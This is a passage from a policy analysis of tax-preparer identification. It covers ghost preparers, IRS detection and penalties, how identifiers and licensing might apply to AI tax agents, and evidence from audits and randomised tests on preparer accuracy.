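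Users also need protection. If the authority suspends the designer's operator on 14 April, she has one day to find another way to file. The operator should have to give her a copy of her draft and documents in a form that other tax software can read, and the authority should give her extra time to file without a penalty. The operator should also have to keep its records and remain liable for the returns it has already sent, so that it can't escape responsibility for them by leaving the register.

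## Finding and penalising preparers and agents that do not identify themselves

A tax authority can suspend only the operators it knows about. To find ghost preparers, the IRS has long looked for signs that one person was working for many taxpayers. *The IRS Has a $180 Million Ghost-Preparer Problem* (Speck, 2026) reports that in the mid-1970s, IRS staff sorted incoming post into "fats and flats". They opened the fat envelopes, which held several returns each, to check whether a preparer had signed the returns and, if not, whether a preparer had filled them in anyway.

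### How ghost preparing works

On a paper return, a ghost preparer leaves the preparer's section blank and tells the client to sign and post it. Online, the ghost preparer can enter the client's details into consumer tax software and file as the client. Either way, the return looks self-prepared to the IRS. Some ordinary tax shops also fail to identify themselves. When GAO investigators posed as customers of commercial preparers in 2006 and 2014, missing signatures and identifying numbers were among the common faults they found.

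Some clients go along with a ghost preparer because the preparer promises a bigger refund than an honest one would. Others never know that the preparer hasn't signed the return, because they may not realise that a paid preparer has to sign, or they may have signed a blank form, which the IRS's *Be informed, not fooled by ghost preparers and tax credit scams* (2026) warns taxpayers never to do.

A client is legally responsible for a tax return whether or not the preparer signs it, and a preparer who didn't sign (a "ghost") may have disappeared by the time the IRS questions it. Suppose a ghost claims a false $4,000 credit and keeps $1,000 of it as a fee. The client gains $3,000 at first but later has to repay $4,000, plus interest and perhaps a penalty.

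The IRS usually has three years to demand more tax, but there is no time limit if the return was fraudulent. A client can lose the time limit even if only the preparer meant to cheat. H.R. 9499, which the House passed on 15 September 2026, would remove the limit only when the taxpayer personally intended to evade tax. Speck expects the bill to linger in the Senate. The change seems fair to honest clients, and it would be equally fair to people whose AI agent invented a deduction. But slow detection would lose more tax, because an authority that took four years to find a ghost preparer could no longer collect from clients who had not known about the fraud.

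TIGTA describes the prosecution of a Missouri preparer who stole at least $52,000 from his clients. He prepared their returns without listing himself, so each one appeared to come from the taxpayer, and took COVID-19 relief payments that the IRS had issued to them. The IRS sent many of these payments to the bank account on a person's latest return, so whoever filled in the form could influence where the money went. Leaving his name off the returns helped him to hide, but prosecutors could charge him with a much more serious crime, and he admitted theft of government property.

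### How the IRS follows a lead

The IRS's *Ghost Preparer Treatment* (2022), part 25.20.2 of its staff manual, sets out the procedure:

1. A lead arrives, usually from a complaint, a search of IRS data, or an analyst who comes across a second ghost while investigating the first.
2. An analyst checks whether the information is current and what else the IRS would need to confirm who the preparer is.
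3. The analyst checks whether another part of the IRS already has a case. If criminal investigators do, the analyst offers them the file and closes the case without contacting the preparer.
4. Otherwise, the analyst searches IRS records, commercial databases and the internet. One test is whether the preparer has declared enough income for the number of returns. Someone who charged 400 clients $200 each, for example, should have declared about $80,000.
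5. The analyst closes the case, writes to or telephones the preparer, or refers the case to another unit, such as the examiners who impose penalties. A preparer can get both a letter and a referral.
6. After a letter, the analyst normally checks about 60 days later whether the preparer has complied, and then checks a second time.

Before examiners consider a penalty solely for missing identification numbers, the preparer gets a letter and 14 days to respond. If the preparer renews an expired preparer tax identification number (PTIN) in that time, the examiners never receive the file. This is reasonable for someone who forgot to renew, but generous to someone who has deliberately avoided identification for years, since the same renewal form keeps their file from the examiners.

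The procedure also depends on somebody noticing the ghost preparer. Clients are well placed to do that, so in 2024, 2025 and 2026 the IRS wrote to taxpayers whose returns showed signs of outside help but named no paid preparer. In 2025, more than 2,000 taxpayers replied. Their answers produced 200 separate leads and 68 potential ghosts whom the IRS could corroborate, Speck reports. The IRS had also tried a machine-learning system called Ghostnet, but found it inadequate for generating usable leads.

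### Why nobody knows how many ghosts there are

In October 2026, GAO reported that the IRS does not know how many ghost preparers there are. Six IRS offices deal with them, and the systems that track cases and their outcomes are not connected. Better record-keeping would help only with the ghost preparers the IRS has already found.

The word "ghost" also covers two different groups. The manual's definition includes paid preparers who give an invalid number, such as an expired PTIN or a Social Security number. They are easy to count because the invalid number appears on the return. Paid preparers who leave the whole section blank are much harder to count, because tens of millions of people who do their own taxes leave it blank too.

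TIGTA recently tried to estimate the harder group and found $180 million in refund claims in 2023 and 2024 on returns that ghosts may have prepared, averaging more than 100 returns and $1.5 million in refunds per ghost. If these figures describe the same people, there were only about 120 of them. Refunds averaged up to $15,000 per return, far more than most taxpayers get. The search therefore probably found the ghosts who inflated refunds the most, since one who added $500 to each refund would be much less conspicuous.

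### What the penalties cost a ghost

For returns filed in 2026, a preparer owes $65 for each return they fail to sign and another $65 for each missing identifying number. Each penalty has a limit of $32,500 a year, which a preparer reaches at 500 returns.

Suppose a ghost preparer has a 1% chance of getting caught. The two penalties total $130 a return, so the ghost would pay $1.30 a return on average. If staying anonymous is worth $50 a return, perhaps because the ghost can charge more for an inflated refund, the penalties would outweigh the gain only if the chance of getting caught exceeded 38%. At a 1% chance, the penalties would have to exceed $5,000 a return.

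The yearly limits make the penalties even weaker for a large service:

| Returns in a year | Both penalties | Per return, if caught | Per return, with a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $13,000 | $130 | $1.30 |
| 500 | $65,000 | $130 | $1.30 |
| 10,000 | $65,000 | $6.50 | 6.5 cents |
| 1,000,000 | $65,000 | 6.5 cents | less than a tenth of a cent |

For a service that files a million returns, each penalty comes to about three cents a return, even if it is certain to be caught. At Perplexity's price of $17 a month, one year of fees from 319 subscribers would cover both penalties for all million users.

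Under present law, an operator might not owe any penalty for failing to sign. In 1985 the IRS excused a software company from signing, and today's regulation defines the signing preparer as an individual. The danger is that a legislature will extend the signing rule to operators and copy the old penalties too.

### The 2018 audit and what has changed since

The IRS has rarely imposed the penalties it already has. TIGTA's *The Internal Revenue Service Lacks a Coordinated Strategy* (2018) identified 72,590 preparers who had used inactive PTINs on at least 2,769,381 returns that the IRS processed in 2016. The penalty was then $50 a return, up to $25,000 a year. TIGTA calculated what the IRS could have charged:

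- 71,698 of the preparers filed fewer than 500 returns each, or 2,008,945 in total. At $50 a return, they could have owed $100.4 million.
- The other 892 had each reached the limit, so they could have owed $25,000 each, or $22.3 million.

Together, these amounts come to just over $122.7 million. The IRS assessed 215 penalties totalling $1,572,055, about 1% of that. Even the penalty total covers several offences, including failing to sign a return or to give the client a copy.

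The 892 large preparers had filed 760,436 returns. Without the limit, they could have owed another $15.7 million.

The IRS objected that TIGTA had ignored the cost of staff time. It estimated that assessing the remaining penalties would take 325,688 hours, or four and a half hours per preparer, and that the same hours spent on ordinary tax examinations would produce $294.7 million in assessments. That is $905 an hour for examinations and $372 an hour for penalties. Penalties would probably compare even less well if only money collected were counted, because the IRS was collecting just 8% of the penalties it imposed on ghost preparers. At that rate, the full $122.7 million in penalties would have brought in less than $10 million.

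A penalty that almost nobody receives gives preparers little reason to renew a PTIN, let alone to stop hiding, so the IRS's argument is good only if the sole purpose of a penalty is to raise money. TIGTA also pointed out that IRS staff were already spending time identifying these preparers, without the authority to penalise them. The IRS identified 4,200 leads on ghosts in the first quarter of the 2017 fiscal year. The office responsible had referred 73 cases for examination in the whole previous fiscal year. Examiners did not treat a missing number as a priority unless they also expected to collect more income tax.

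A trial had better results. The IRS penalised 59 preparers in three rounds, whether or not they also owed tax, and assessed about $1.26 million. This averaged about $21,000 per preparer, the equivalent of $50 penalties on more than 400 returns. The IRS could therefore choose cases with substantial penalties, and it considered the results favourable.

By November 2022, the manual included a regular process for referring preparers who had only failed to give a valid number, starting with the 14-day letter. There is little sign that this has solved the problem. Speck's *TIGTA: 2.2 Million Tax Returns Prepared Using Noncompliant PTINs* (2026) describes an October 2026 evaluation that found more than 38,000 preparers with noncompliant PTINs. They had prepared over 2.2 million returns for the 2025 season, and the IRS could have charged them about $92 million. The number of preparers is much lower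 than in 2016, but the number of returns has fallen far less, and the two studies may not have covered quite the same violations.

A return with an invalid preparer tax identification number (PTIN) is not necessarily wrong, since some preparers may simply have let their PTIN lapse. More worryingly, at least six people prepared 371 returns while in prison, claiming nearly $2.1 million in refunds. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) also identified 12,000 PTINs as higher risk because every return prepared under them claimed a refund. Almost 1,000 of those belonged to dead people or had been suspended or revoked by the IRS.

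The IRS Advisory Council, a group of outside advisers, made recommendations on ghost preparers on 18 November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *IRS Advisory Council Issues Annual Report With 33 Recommendations* (2026), the council addressed preparers' use of AI separately, in terms of professional responsibility and the confidentiality of taxpayers' information. Neither topic obviously covers an agent that prepares returns with no human preparer.

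### Stronger sanctions

If the limit on penalties were removed, an operator that left its identifier off a million returns would owe $130 million instead of $65,000. That is $130 per user, or 64% of a year's subscription at $17 a month. The change would matter much less for human preparers who don't identify themselves, since nearly 99% of the preparers in the 2018 audit were below the limit anyway.

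An uncapped penalty could also ruin an honest operator. If a faulty update removed the identifier from 100,000 returns in one day, the operator would owe $13 million for what might be a formatting error. A rule could waive the penalty for operators that report the fault promptly and supply the missing identifiers, and impose the full amount on any that left them out deliberately.

Larger penalties are of little use against people who cannot or will not pay. Tax Notes' *TIGTA Criticizes IRS Efforts at Curbing Preparer Misconduct* (2018) argues that the IRS should concentrate on stopping bad preparers from working and largely disregard advice to assess large penalties it will struggle to collect.

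**Injunctions.** A court can forbid someone to prepare returns. Only 70 preparers received such an order in 2016, partly because the Justice Department must go to court for each one. One preparer, Brooks, told IRS agents in 2012 that he did not sign the returns he filed electronically. He filed 600 to 800 electronic returns a year for the next four years, and he continued his fraudulent work while awaiting trial.

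An injunction should work better against an operator than against human ghosts, because one order could stop a service with a million users, while stopping a million returns by human ghosts might take thousands of orders. The order would have to cover the owners as well as the company, as with removal from a register, and an operator abroad might ignore it.

Anyone who wilfully prepares a false return faces up to three years in prison and a fine of up to $100,000, or $500,000 for a corporation. The IRS completed 248 criminal investigations of preparers in the 2016 fiscal year, and those convicted of fraud received an average sentence of 22 months. More recently, a court sentenced a ghost preparer in Houston to 14 months, and she agreed to pay more than $240,000 in restitution.

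Prison is a far stronger deterrent than a $65 penalty, but prosecutors must prove intent beyond reasonable doubt. This offence also requires a false return, so it doesn't cover a ghost preparer whose returns are accurate. The draft behind the tax administration bill that the Senate passed in September would have made wilfully leaving off a PTIN a crime in itself. In the House, H.R. 6323 would replace the penalty for a missing number with penalties for using an invalid number or somebody else's, according to the text on Bill Sponsor, a website that tracks legislation.

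Refusing the submission would be the easiest sanction to apply, because a computer can check a preparer tax identification number (PTIN) in seconds. The IRS deliberately accepts returns with noncompliant PTINs, since rejecting them would burden the taxpayer and could delay a refund. Rejection might also backfire, because a preparer whose PTIN had expired could leave the preparer section blank and resubmit the return instead of renewing the number. The IRS would then lose its only sign that a preparer was involved.

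The tax agency can't reject every return with a blank preparer section, because most of them come from people who did their own taxes. It could instead ask every taxpayer whether another person or a program decided what to claim, and if so, which one. Taxpayers would then have to answer "no" to leave the section blank, so a blank section would no longer be ambiguous. Clients who had agreed to hide their preparer would lie, but others might wonder why their preparer wanted them to say that nobody had helped.

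### Agents that look like their users

If the freelance designer gives an agent her password for a tax website, the agent can log in as her and file a return that names no preparer. The website then has difficulty telling the agent from her, much as Amazon had difficulty telling Perplexity's shopping assistant from a customer.

A receiving body does have some signals, but honest people can produce them too:

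| Signal | What it may indicate | An innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Many accounts used from one network address | one service filing for many people | a library or a volunteer tax clinic |
| A long form completed in seconds | software entering the figures | figures imported from last year's return |
| No mouse movement, or very regular movement | an agent controlling the browser | a screen reader or voice control |
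| The same unusual deduction on many returns | one program repeating a decision | people in the same trade |
| Several refunds sent to one bank account | a preparer taking clients' money | a family that shares an account |

Volunteer clinics are especially hard to distinguish from ghost preparers because they prepare many returns from one place and have no duty to provide a PTIN. People with disabilities could also attract suspicion just because they use software to control their computers.

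An operator that wants to hide can make its agent type more slowly, or run it on the user's own computer so that there is no shared network address to notice. Signals such as typing speed and shared addresses are therefore likely to catch careless operators more often than determined ones.

The IRS's letters to taxpayers provide the closest evidence on how often such signals mislead. The IRS wrote to people whose returns looked suspicious, and more than 2,000 replies produced only 200 leads. This suggests that signs of outside help are poor proof of a ghost preparer, although the number of leads may understate how many taxpayers used one, because some may have protected their preparer and several may have named the same one.

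Even an accurate detector would accuse many honest users if unidentified agents were rare. Suppose people file 10 million returns through their own accounts, and unidentified agents prepared 1% of them. A detector that catches 90% of the agents' returns and wrongly flags only 2% of the others would produce these results:

| | Returns | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared by an unidentified agent | 100,000 | 90,000 |
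| Prepared by the user | 9,900,000 | 198,000 |

More than two thirds of the flagged returns would be honest. If each return took the four and a half hours that the IRS allowed for a penalty case, checking all 288,000 would take about 1.3 million hours, four times as many as the work the IRS said it lacked the resources for in 2018.

The signals are more useful for finding a service than for judging one return. If 5,000 returns contain the same odd treatment of rent, the authority can write to 50 of the taxpayers and ask what they used. If 40 name the same agent, the authority has found the operator and need not accuse anyone else. The letter should ask for help and promise not to penalise users for the operator's failure to identify itself. Otherwise, users may think it safest to say they did the return alone.

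### Whether AI analysis could replace licensing

Galler and Soled (2025), in *AI and the Regulation of Tax Return Preparers*, argue that AI could examine electronic returns, and the PTINs on them, to identify preparers who neglect their duties. The IRS could then hold those preparers accountable without making every preparer take courses and exams. They expect this to raise billions of dollars and avoid needless administrative burdens.

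One strength of the argument is that returns show what a preparer does for clients every year, while an exam tests only what the preparer knows on one day. The IRS also already has much of the data, and a risk-scoring system that compares preparers on more than 50 characteristics, such as how many of their clients itemise deductions.

In the 2018 audit, TIGTA used this kind of data to find more than 10,900 preparers who had filed at least 25 returns and claimed a refund on every one. It also found more than 3,800 preparers whose clients lived in widely scattered states, which could mean several people were sharing a PTIN.

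These patterns can also have innocent causes. Suppose an honest preparer has 25 clients, mainly low-paid employees, and each has a 95% chance of being due a refund. The preparer would have a 28% chance of claiming refunds for all of them. If each client's chance were 75%, that figure would fall below 0.1%. A good model would allow for differences in clientele, but a simple rule would mostly flag preparers who serve the poor. For returns processed in 2015, the IRS's scoring system found at least one warning sign for 97,353 of 476,054 preparers, or 20%. These warning signs may help the IRS decide whom to look at first, but they cannot justify penalising a fifth of the profession.

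A larger difficulty is that the analysis depends on preparers identifying themselves. A preparer who expects AI to examine every return with their PTIN has a new reason to leave the number off the worst ones. Ghostnet, an attempt to find those returns without the number, failed. Newer AI models might do better, but they would still need reliable examples to learn from, and the IRS has confirmed few ghost preparers.

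The IRS would also need staff to act on better analysis, and it already had thousands of leads that nobody followed up. AI could help by preparing case files and ranking them by strength, so that an examiner spends less than four and a half hours on each. But somebody would still have to hear the preparer's side and collect the money.

Licensing can stop some bad returns before they are filed, whereas analysis normally finds them afterwards, when the refund may be gone, so analysis does not fully replace licensing for human preparers. It is a better substitute for AI agents, because an operator's software applies similar reasoning to every user. An authority could compare thousands of an operator's returns and soon see whether the software was treating rent wrongly, but it would still need the operator's identifier to know which returns to compare.

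### Why duties on operators may reach further

A human ghost preparer can find clients by word of mouth and take cash. A commercial AI agent usually needs a website and a way to charge subscribers, and it is unlikely to attract a million users without being noticed. The tax authority should therefore be able to identify the business behind the agent, even though it may struggle to recognise the returns the agent prepares.

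An official could subscribe for $17 and test the service with a fictional taxpayer, as with registered operators, to see whether the return included an identifier. The official would arrange beforehand for the authority's computers to recognise the test and pay no refund. GAO used a similar method in its undercover visits to human preparers, but each visit tested only one shop, while a test of an agent can show how it treats all its users. Testing 200 operators ten times each would cost $34,000 in subscriptions if every test needed its own one-month account. This method would not require users to prove that they had typed their own tax returns.

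A rule could give operators these duties:

- attach an identifier to every submission their agent completes, even if the user presses the last button
- use a separate login for agents wherever the receiving body offers one, instead of the user's password
- tell the user, before filing, which company the submission will name
- keep a list of the submissions, so that the authority can find them if the identifier is missing.

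The second duty also requires the receiving body to let agents log in as agents. If a tax website has no login for agents, or blocks every agent that identifies itself, an honest operator has to either use the customer's password or not offer the service. If the website did accept agents that identify themselves, the authority could treat a hidden agent as suspicious, because the operator would have had an alternative.

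Companies between the agent and the authority could also help. An agent that files through the designer's tax software still relies on an IRS-approved company to transmit the return. The IRS could require that company to ask whether an agent is completing the return and to pass on the answer. The company should not have to guess from mouse movements, since it would then face the same problem of accusing honest users.

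If an operator ignored the rule, the authority could order approved providers to stop accepting its returns and ask a court to stop payment companies from collecting its fees. These measures would put pressure on a foreign operator even if it had no staff or property in the country. They would do little about a free program that people run on their own computers, or a small group that sells access to an agent through private messages. To find those, the authority would have to rely on complaints and patterns in the returns, much as it does with human ghost preparers.

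## Judging whether identification reduces tax fraud and error

The PTIN became compulsory for every paid preparer in the United States in January 2011, which left no similar group without one for comparison. No published study appears to isolate the PTIN's effect on fraud. There is better evidence on what the IRS can do once it knows who prepared a return, and on how error rates differ between kinds of preparer.

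### Before and after 2011

*Return Preparer Industry Analysis*, by the IRS researchers Langetieg, Payne and Vigil, compares the years before and after the change. The number of people who signed returns as preparers fell from 980,000 in 2010 to 660,000 in 2013. The number of returns they signed stayed near 81 million, so the average per preparer rose from 82 returns a year to 122.

The rule did not necessarily drive a third of preparers out of business or underground. Their number had already fallen by 20% between 2004 and 2010. After 2011, some preparers who had signed under two numbers began to use one, and supervised preparers had to let their supervisors sign instead. Most of those who disappeared had done very little work. Between 2011 and 2013, the number of preparers with fewer than five returns fell by about 107,000. They could have accounted for at most 430,000 returns, or about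 0.5% of the total, so all of them could have become ghost preparers without visibly changing the number of prepared returns.

Langetieg and colleagues also looked at math errors, such as wrong sums and missing entries, that the IRS catches while processing a return. After adjusting for the use of software and electronic filing, they found that PTIN holders made fewer of these errors than preparers without a PTIN. But preparers who ignored the legal requirement to have one may have been more careless in general, which could explain the difference. Math errors are also a poor guide to fraud, because a return that claims a nonexistent child can be free of them.

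Even a sudden improvement in 2011 would have had several possible causes, because other rules changed at about the same time. That year the IRS began to phase in compulsory electronic filing for preparers. It also tightened its checks on claims for the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), the benefit for low-paid workers, and began to introduce the competency tests that the courts later stopped in *Loving*.

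### What a clean test would need

If the IRS were introducing the PTIN today, it could randomly choose half the counties to start two years early. It would then audit a random sample of returns from both halves, including returns that name no preparer. If it audited only signed returns, preparers who responded by not signing would drop out of the sample, and the rule would appear to have worked.

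The sample would have to be large. Suppose 60% of returns contain an error and the number reduces that share to 57%. The IRS would need about 4,200 audits in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting the change, and more if returns from the same county or preparer tend to contain the same mistakes.

A government that has not yet required identifiers from all AI agents could still run a test like this. Choosing users at random would not work well, because an operator normally runs the same software for all its users. If the rule made the operator more careful, returns without an identifier would improve too, and the comparison would miss the improvement. Choosing operators at random avoids this problem, but a market with ten large operators would have only five in each group, so one faulty update could decide the result.

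In a small market, the best available method may be to audit random returns before the rule begins and for several years afterwards. Before the rule, auditors would have to ask taxpayers whether an agent had prepared the return, since no identifier would show it. Returns that people prepared without an agent could serve as a rough comparison, to account for changes in tax law that affect everyone.

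### The randomised tests on preparers

The IRS has run randomised tests on preparers who already had a PTIN. Masken's *IRS Preparer-Level Treatment Tests* describes two rounds, run before the 2013 and 2014 filing seasons. Investigating a preparer normally involves auditing about 30 clients, which is too expensive for most cases. Masken's office wanted to know whether something cheaper could improve the work of preparers whom the IRS would otherwise leave alone.

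The main tests concerned Schedule C, the form on which sole traders such as the freelance designer report business income and expenses. Random audits had shown that paid preparers completed about 75% of returns with this form, and that about 75% of those returns contained errors. The tests worked like this:

1. The IRS used random audits of returns for 2006 and 2007 to build a model that flags Schedule C returns likely to contain an error. It then checked the model against audits for 2008.
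2. It selected preparers who had an active PTIN and had prepared at least 20 Schedule C returns, making up at least 15% of their work. The model also had to have flagged at least 51% of those Schedule C returns.
3. It removed preparers whom other IRS offices were already pursuing. This left 9,600 in the first year and 6,800 in the second.
4. It randomly assigned preparers to a treatment or a control group, with a target of about 1,250 in each.
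5. Before the filing season, preparers in the treatment groups received a visit or a letter. On a visit, an IRS agent discussed problems on returns the preparer had completed. The "due diligence" letter reminded preparers to ask clients reasonable questions, and warned that they and their clients might face an audit. Another letter, which the IRS used only in the first year, also recommended four hours of courses.
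6. After the season, the IRS ran the model again. It counted a preparer as a success if the flagged share of their Schedule C returns had fallen by at least 5 percentage points. It had chosen this definition before seeing any results.

Some preparers in the control groups also improved by 5 points, so the useful figure is the gap between the two groups' success rates:

| Treatment | Gap in 2013 | Gap in 2014 | Cost per preparer |
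|---|---|---|---|
| Visit | 12 points | 13 points | over $100 |
| Due diligence letter | 7 points | 9 points | under $1 |
| Letter recommending courses | 8 points | not used | under $1 |

The 12-point gap is a difference in the share of preparers who succeeded, not a drop in the share of returns flagged. If 40 of every 100 preparers in the control group had succeeded, for example, 52 of every 100 who received a visit would have done so. Across the treatments, the successful preparers reduced their flagged share by an average of 18 points.

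The due diligence letter probably did not become more effective in the second year, when the IRS sent it only to preparers with professional credentials. In the first year, when everyone in the pool was eligible, the gap for preparers without credentials was only 5 points. The letter therefore seems to have worked least well on preparers without credentials, the group that worries the IRS most.

Visits worked better than letters but cost far more, and the IRS stopped them. For every 100 preparers, visits cost over $10,000 and produced 12 extra successes in the first year, or more than $830 each. Due diligence letters cost less than $100 and produced seven, or less than $15 each.

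### Whether the treated preparers hid

Masken found little sign that preparers stop signing returns after a warning from the IRS. In the first year, 3% of the preparers chosen for a visit disappeared from the next season's returns, compared with 2% of their control group, a difference small enough to be chance. In the second year, the rate was 2% for both groups, and the letters made no difference either.

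A preparer could also have kept signing most returns while leaving their PTIN off the worst ones. The test would have counted this as a success because it lowered the preparer's flagged share, but the clients with those returns would have appeared to leave the preparer. Among clients whose returns the model flagged in both years, 22% left successful preparers who had received a visit, compared with 26% in the control group. For the due diligence letter, the rate was 27% in both groups. These rates are reassuring, but they cover only successful preparers, and random assignment does not guarantee that the successful preparers in each group were alike.

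The bigger weakness is that the IRS measured success with its model instead of auditing the returns. A preparer could have changed whatever the model was detecting without making the returns more accurate. Masken's estimate that the first year's treatments moved about 18,300 taxpayers towards compliance depends on the model being right.

The same problem affects a separate test on the Additional Child Tax Credit, which can give parents a refund even if they owe no tax. Some children on these claims have a number issued by the IRS because they are not eligible for a Social Security number. About 1% of preparers accounted for 60% of such children. The IRS wrote to 3,500 preparers with many of these claims, explaining a change to the form without accusing anyone of a mistake. Masken estimates that the letter led them to claim the credit for about 18,700 fewer of these children. The IRS did not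 check whether the letter had frightened off families who qualified, so some of the missing claims may have been valid.

All the preparers in these tests, including the control groups, had an active PTIN. The IRS used the number to group returns by preparer, decide whom to contact, and measure the results a year later. It left out preparers without an active PTIN because it thought they needed a different treatment. The tests are therefore good evidence that an identifier can be useful to a tax authority, but they do not show what happens when the authority starts to require one.

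The authority also needs an up-to-date address. The IRS has a similar programme for preparers who file doubtful EITC claims. The Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC)* (2015) reports that 24% of the programme's main warning letters were undeliverable in 2012 and 36% in 2014.

That programme also shows how easily an agency can overstate its success. The IRS estimated that it had protected $2.4 billion in EITC claims since 2012. If a return broke one of the programme's rules, the IRS treated the whole credit as wrong without auditing the return, even though the family might have qualified for some or all of it. Meanwhile, the government considered 27% of EITC payments improper, slightly more than the 25% it had measured in 2004.

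A tax authority that sent similar letters to AI operators should judge the result by auditing some of their returns, not by counting how many returns its own model still flags.

### How often preparers make mistakes

Undercover visits avoid some of these problems because the investigators know what the correct return is. In 2006, GAO sent staff to 19 outlets of tax preparation chains in one metropolitan area. Some posed as a plumber with work on the side, and others as a single mother who earned extra money from babysitting. Only two of the 19 returns showed the correct refund. The staff told every preparer about the extra income, but ten left it off the return, and several said that reporting it was the customer's decision because the IRS would not otherwise know.

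GAO repeated the exercise in 2014, this time with 19 randomly selected preparers. Again, only two calculated the correct refund, according to GAO's *In a Limited Study Preparers Made Significant Errors*. Twelve left out income such as cash tips, and the refunds ranged from $52 too low to $3,718 too high.

The PTIN became compulsory between these two rounds, and the score did not change. This is weak evidence that the PTIN had no effect, because GAO visited different kinds of preparer in each round and warned that neither set of results applied to preparers generally. The samples were also small. Even if both had been random, two correct returns out of 19 would be consistent with a true rate of correct returns from about 1% to 33%.

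Random audits cover many more returns. For tax years 2006 to 2009, they found errors on about 60% of returns from paid preparers and 50% of those that people prepared themselves, according to GAO. The gap does not show that hiring a preparer makes a return worse, because people with complicated finances are more likely to hire one, and a preparer may repeat a client's lie without knowing it. The gap was similar in 2001, at 56% to 47%. Both sets of figures predate the PTIN requirement, so they would make a useful baseline for later years.

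The most detailed figures by type of preparer come from an IRS study of EITC claims for 2006 to 2008, which the Congressional Research Service's *The Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC)* summarises:

| Who prepared the return | EITC returns that claimed too much | Share of EITC dollars claimed in error |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers in IRS programmes | 20–26% | 11–13% |
| National tax preparation firm | 35–44% | 20–30% |
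| The taxpayer | 39–47% | 28–39% |
| Enrolled agent | 42–46% | 24–29% |
| Certified public accountant | 47–49% | 27–31% |
| Other preparer without credentials | 49–54% | 33–40% |

The estimates are ranges because some taxpayers did not respond to the audit. The higher figure in each range assumes that all of them claimed the credit wrongly, while the lower one assumes that they were about as accurate as similar taxpayers who did respond.

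Preparers without credentials did worst, but the national firms claimed too much less often than accountants did. One possible reason is that a large firm can train its staff on the same few credits and check their work. This would be encouraging for AI operators, which also process many similar returns. However, the IRS warned that taxpayers do not choose preparers at random. Somebody who wants to claim a nephew as a son may avoid a firm that asks where the child lives. The figures therefore cannot separate the effect of the preparer's ability from that of the client's honesty.

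A more recent test, during the 2025 filing season, included a check on PTINs. Testers for the Center for Taxpayer Rights, a nonprofit, made 53 visits to preparers without credentials in six states and obtained 25 returns. Most of the preparers were small independent businesses, according to Accounting Today's *Mystery shoppers find widespread problems at tax preparers*. For an unmarried couple with two children, nine of 11 returns were wrong. All eight returns for a sole trader were also wrong, with preparers inventing deductions or leaving out cash income, according to Leddy's *New Report Fuels Calls to Regulate Uncredentialed Tax Preparers*. The other six returns, for a household of two adults and a young child, all showed the wrong refund.

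An identifier clearly does not make a preparer competent. Of the 25 returns, only two were correct and 21 carried a PTIN, so at least 19 of the preparers who identified themselves had made a mistake.

The test probably overstates how error-prone these preparers are, though. In the other 28 visits, the preparer refused to complete a return, typically because the tester had no Social Security card for a child. Refusing was often the careful choice, so the error rate may leave out the most careful preparers. The testers also visited no accountants or enrolled agents for comparison.

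### Whether preparers went underground

If identification mainly pushes preparers into hiding, the number of returns that appear self-prepared should rise. This did happen among people who claimed the EITC. Between 2008 and 2012, the share of their returns that named a paid preparer fell from 72% to 62%, according to Tax Notes' *EITC Snapshot* (2014):

| Filing season | Named a paid preparer | Appeared self-prepared | Paid share |
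|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 16.8 million | 6.6 million | 72% |
| 2009 | 16.6 million | 7.2 million | 70% |
| 2010 | 17.6 million | 8.7 million | 67% |
| 2011 | 17.2 million | 9.4 million | 65% |
| 2012 | 17.0 million | 10.3 million | 62% |

The figures are IRS data, but the table comes from a letter to Congress from H&R Block, the tax preparation chain. The company wanted people who prepare their own returns to answer more questions about their eligibility, as its customers had to, so it had an interest in drawing attention to the shift.

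The timing gives little reason to blame the PTIN. The paid share fell by about 5 points in the two years before the PTIN became compulsory and by slightly less in the two years after. Slightly more returns named a preparer in 2012 than in 2008. Nearly all the change in the share came from returns that appeared self-prepared, which rose by 3.6 million while total EITC claims rose by 3.8 million. Many of the new claimants may have been people who already did their own taxes and lost income during the recession.

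Cheap or free software may also have drawn EITC claimants away from paid preparers. Tax Notes suggests that they were becoming more comfortable with software and had better access to the internet. The share of other taxpayers who used a paid preparer fell only from 58% in 2009 to 57% in 2012, which suggests that software was not drawing everyone away. It could still explain the larger drop among EITC claimants if low-income families were catching up with people who had gone online earlier.

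Preparers' duties became stricter for EITC returns in particular. Since 2011, preparers have had to complete a checklist on the client's income and children, submit it with the return, and ask for more information if something looks wrong. The penalty for neglecting these duties could reach $500 a return. People who file for themselves do not have to complete the checklist, so clients can avoid the questions by filing alone, and preparers can avoid them by leaving the return unsigned. According to Tax Notes, ghost preparation was probably rising for this reason.

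The fall continued after 2012. The Taxpayer Advocate Service puts the paid share at 55% for 2013 returns, most of which were probably filed in 2014. That would be a faster decline than before, although the two sources may count returns slightly differently. A faster decline would fit the stricter duties better than the PTIN, since the IRS began proposing penalties for missing checklists in fiscal year 2013.

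Ghost preparers probably account for some of the shift, but nobody knows how much. If the share of returns naming a paid preparer had stayed at its 2008 level, another 2.6 million returns would have named one in 2012. That figure equals the number of hidden returns only if ghost preparers caused the entire shift, which seems very unlikely.

The Taxpayer Advocate Service suggests that when a preparer disappears from the records, the IRS could look up their former clients and check the next year's returns. If most of those clients now appear to prepare their own returns, with the same mistakes as before, the preparer may still be doing the work. The IRS could then ask the clients for the name of anyone who helped them. A tax authority that had kept the earlier returns could run the same check when an AI operator suddenly stopped attaching its identifier.

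The EITC checklist also shows the risk of attaching too many duties to an identifier. Suppose an agent that identifies itself must ask the designer ten questions about her home office, while a person who files alone answers none. Users who want to avoid the questions would then have a reason to choose an agent that doesn't identify itself. Asking every taxpayer the same questions, whoever prepared the return, would remove that reason.

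### Identification and licensing

Oregon and California have regulated preparers since the 1970s, which makes it possible to look at competence separately from identification.

GAO's *Tax Preparers* (2008) uses random audits of returns for 2001 to compare Oregon and California with the rest of the country, allowing for differences such as how complicated the returns were. It counts a return as accurate if the audit changed the tax by less than $100. At the time of the study, Oregon required preparers to take 80 hours of courses and pass an exam that only 54% of candidates passed. New preparers there also had to work under someone more qualified. California required 60 hours of courses, registration and a bond, but no exam.

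The odds that a paid preparer's return was accurate were 72% higher in Oregon than elsewhere, and 22% lower in California. Odds are the number of accurate returns divided by the number of inaccurate ones, so if half of comparable returns elsewhere were accurate, 63% would be accurate in Oregon. The Oregon estimate is imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 5% to 181% higher odds, which in the same example would mean that between 51% and 74% of Oregon's returns were accurate.

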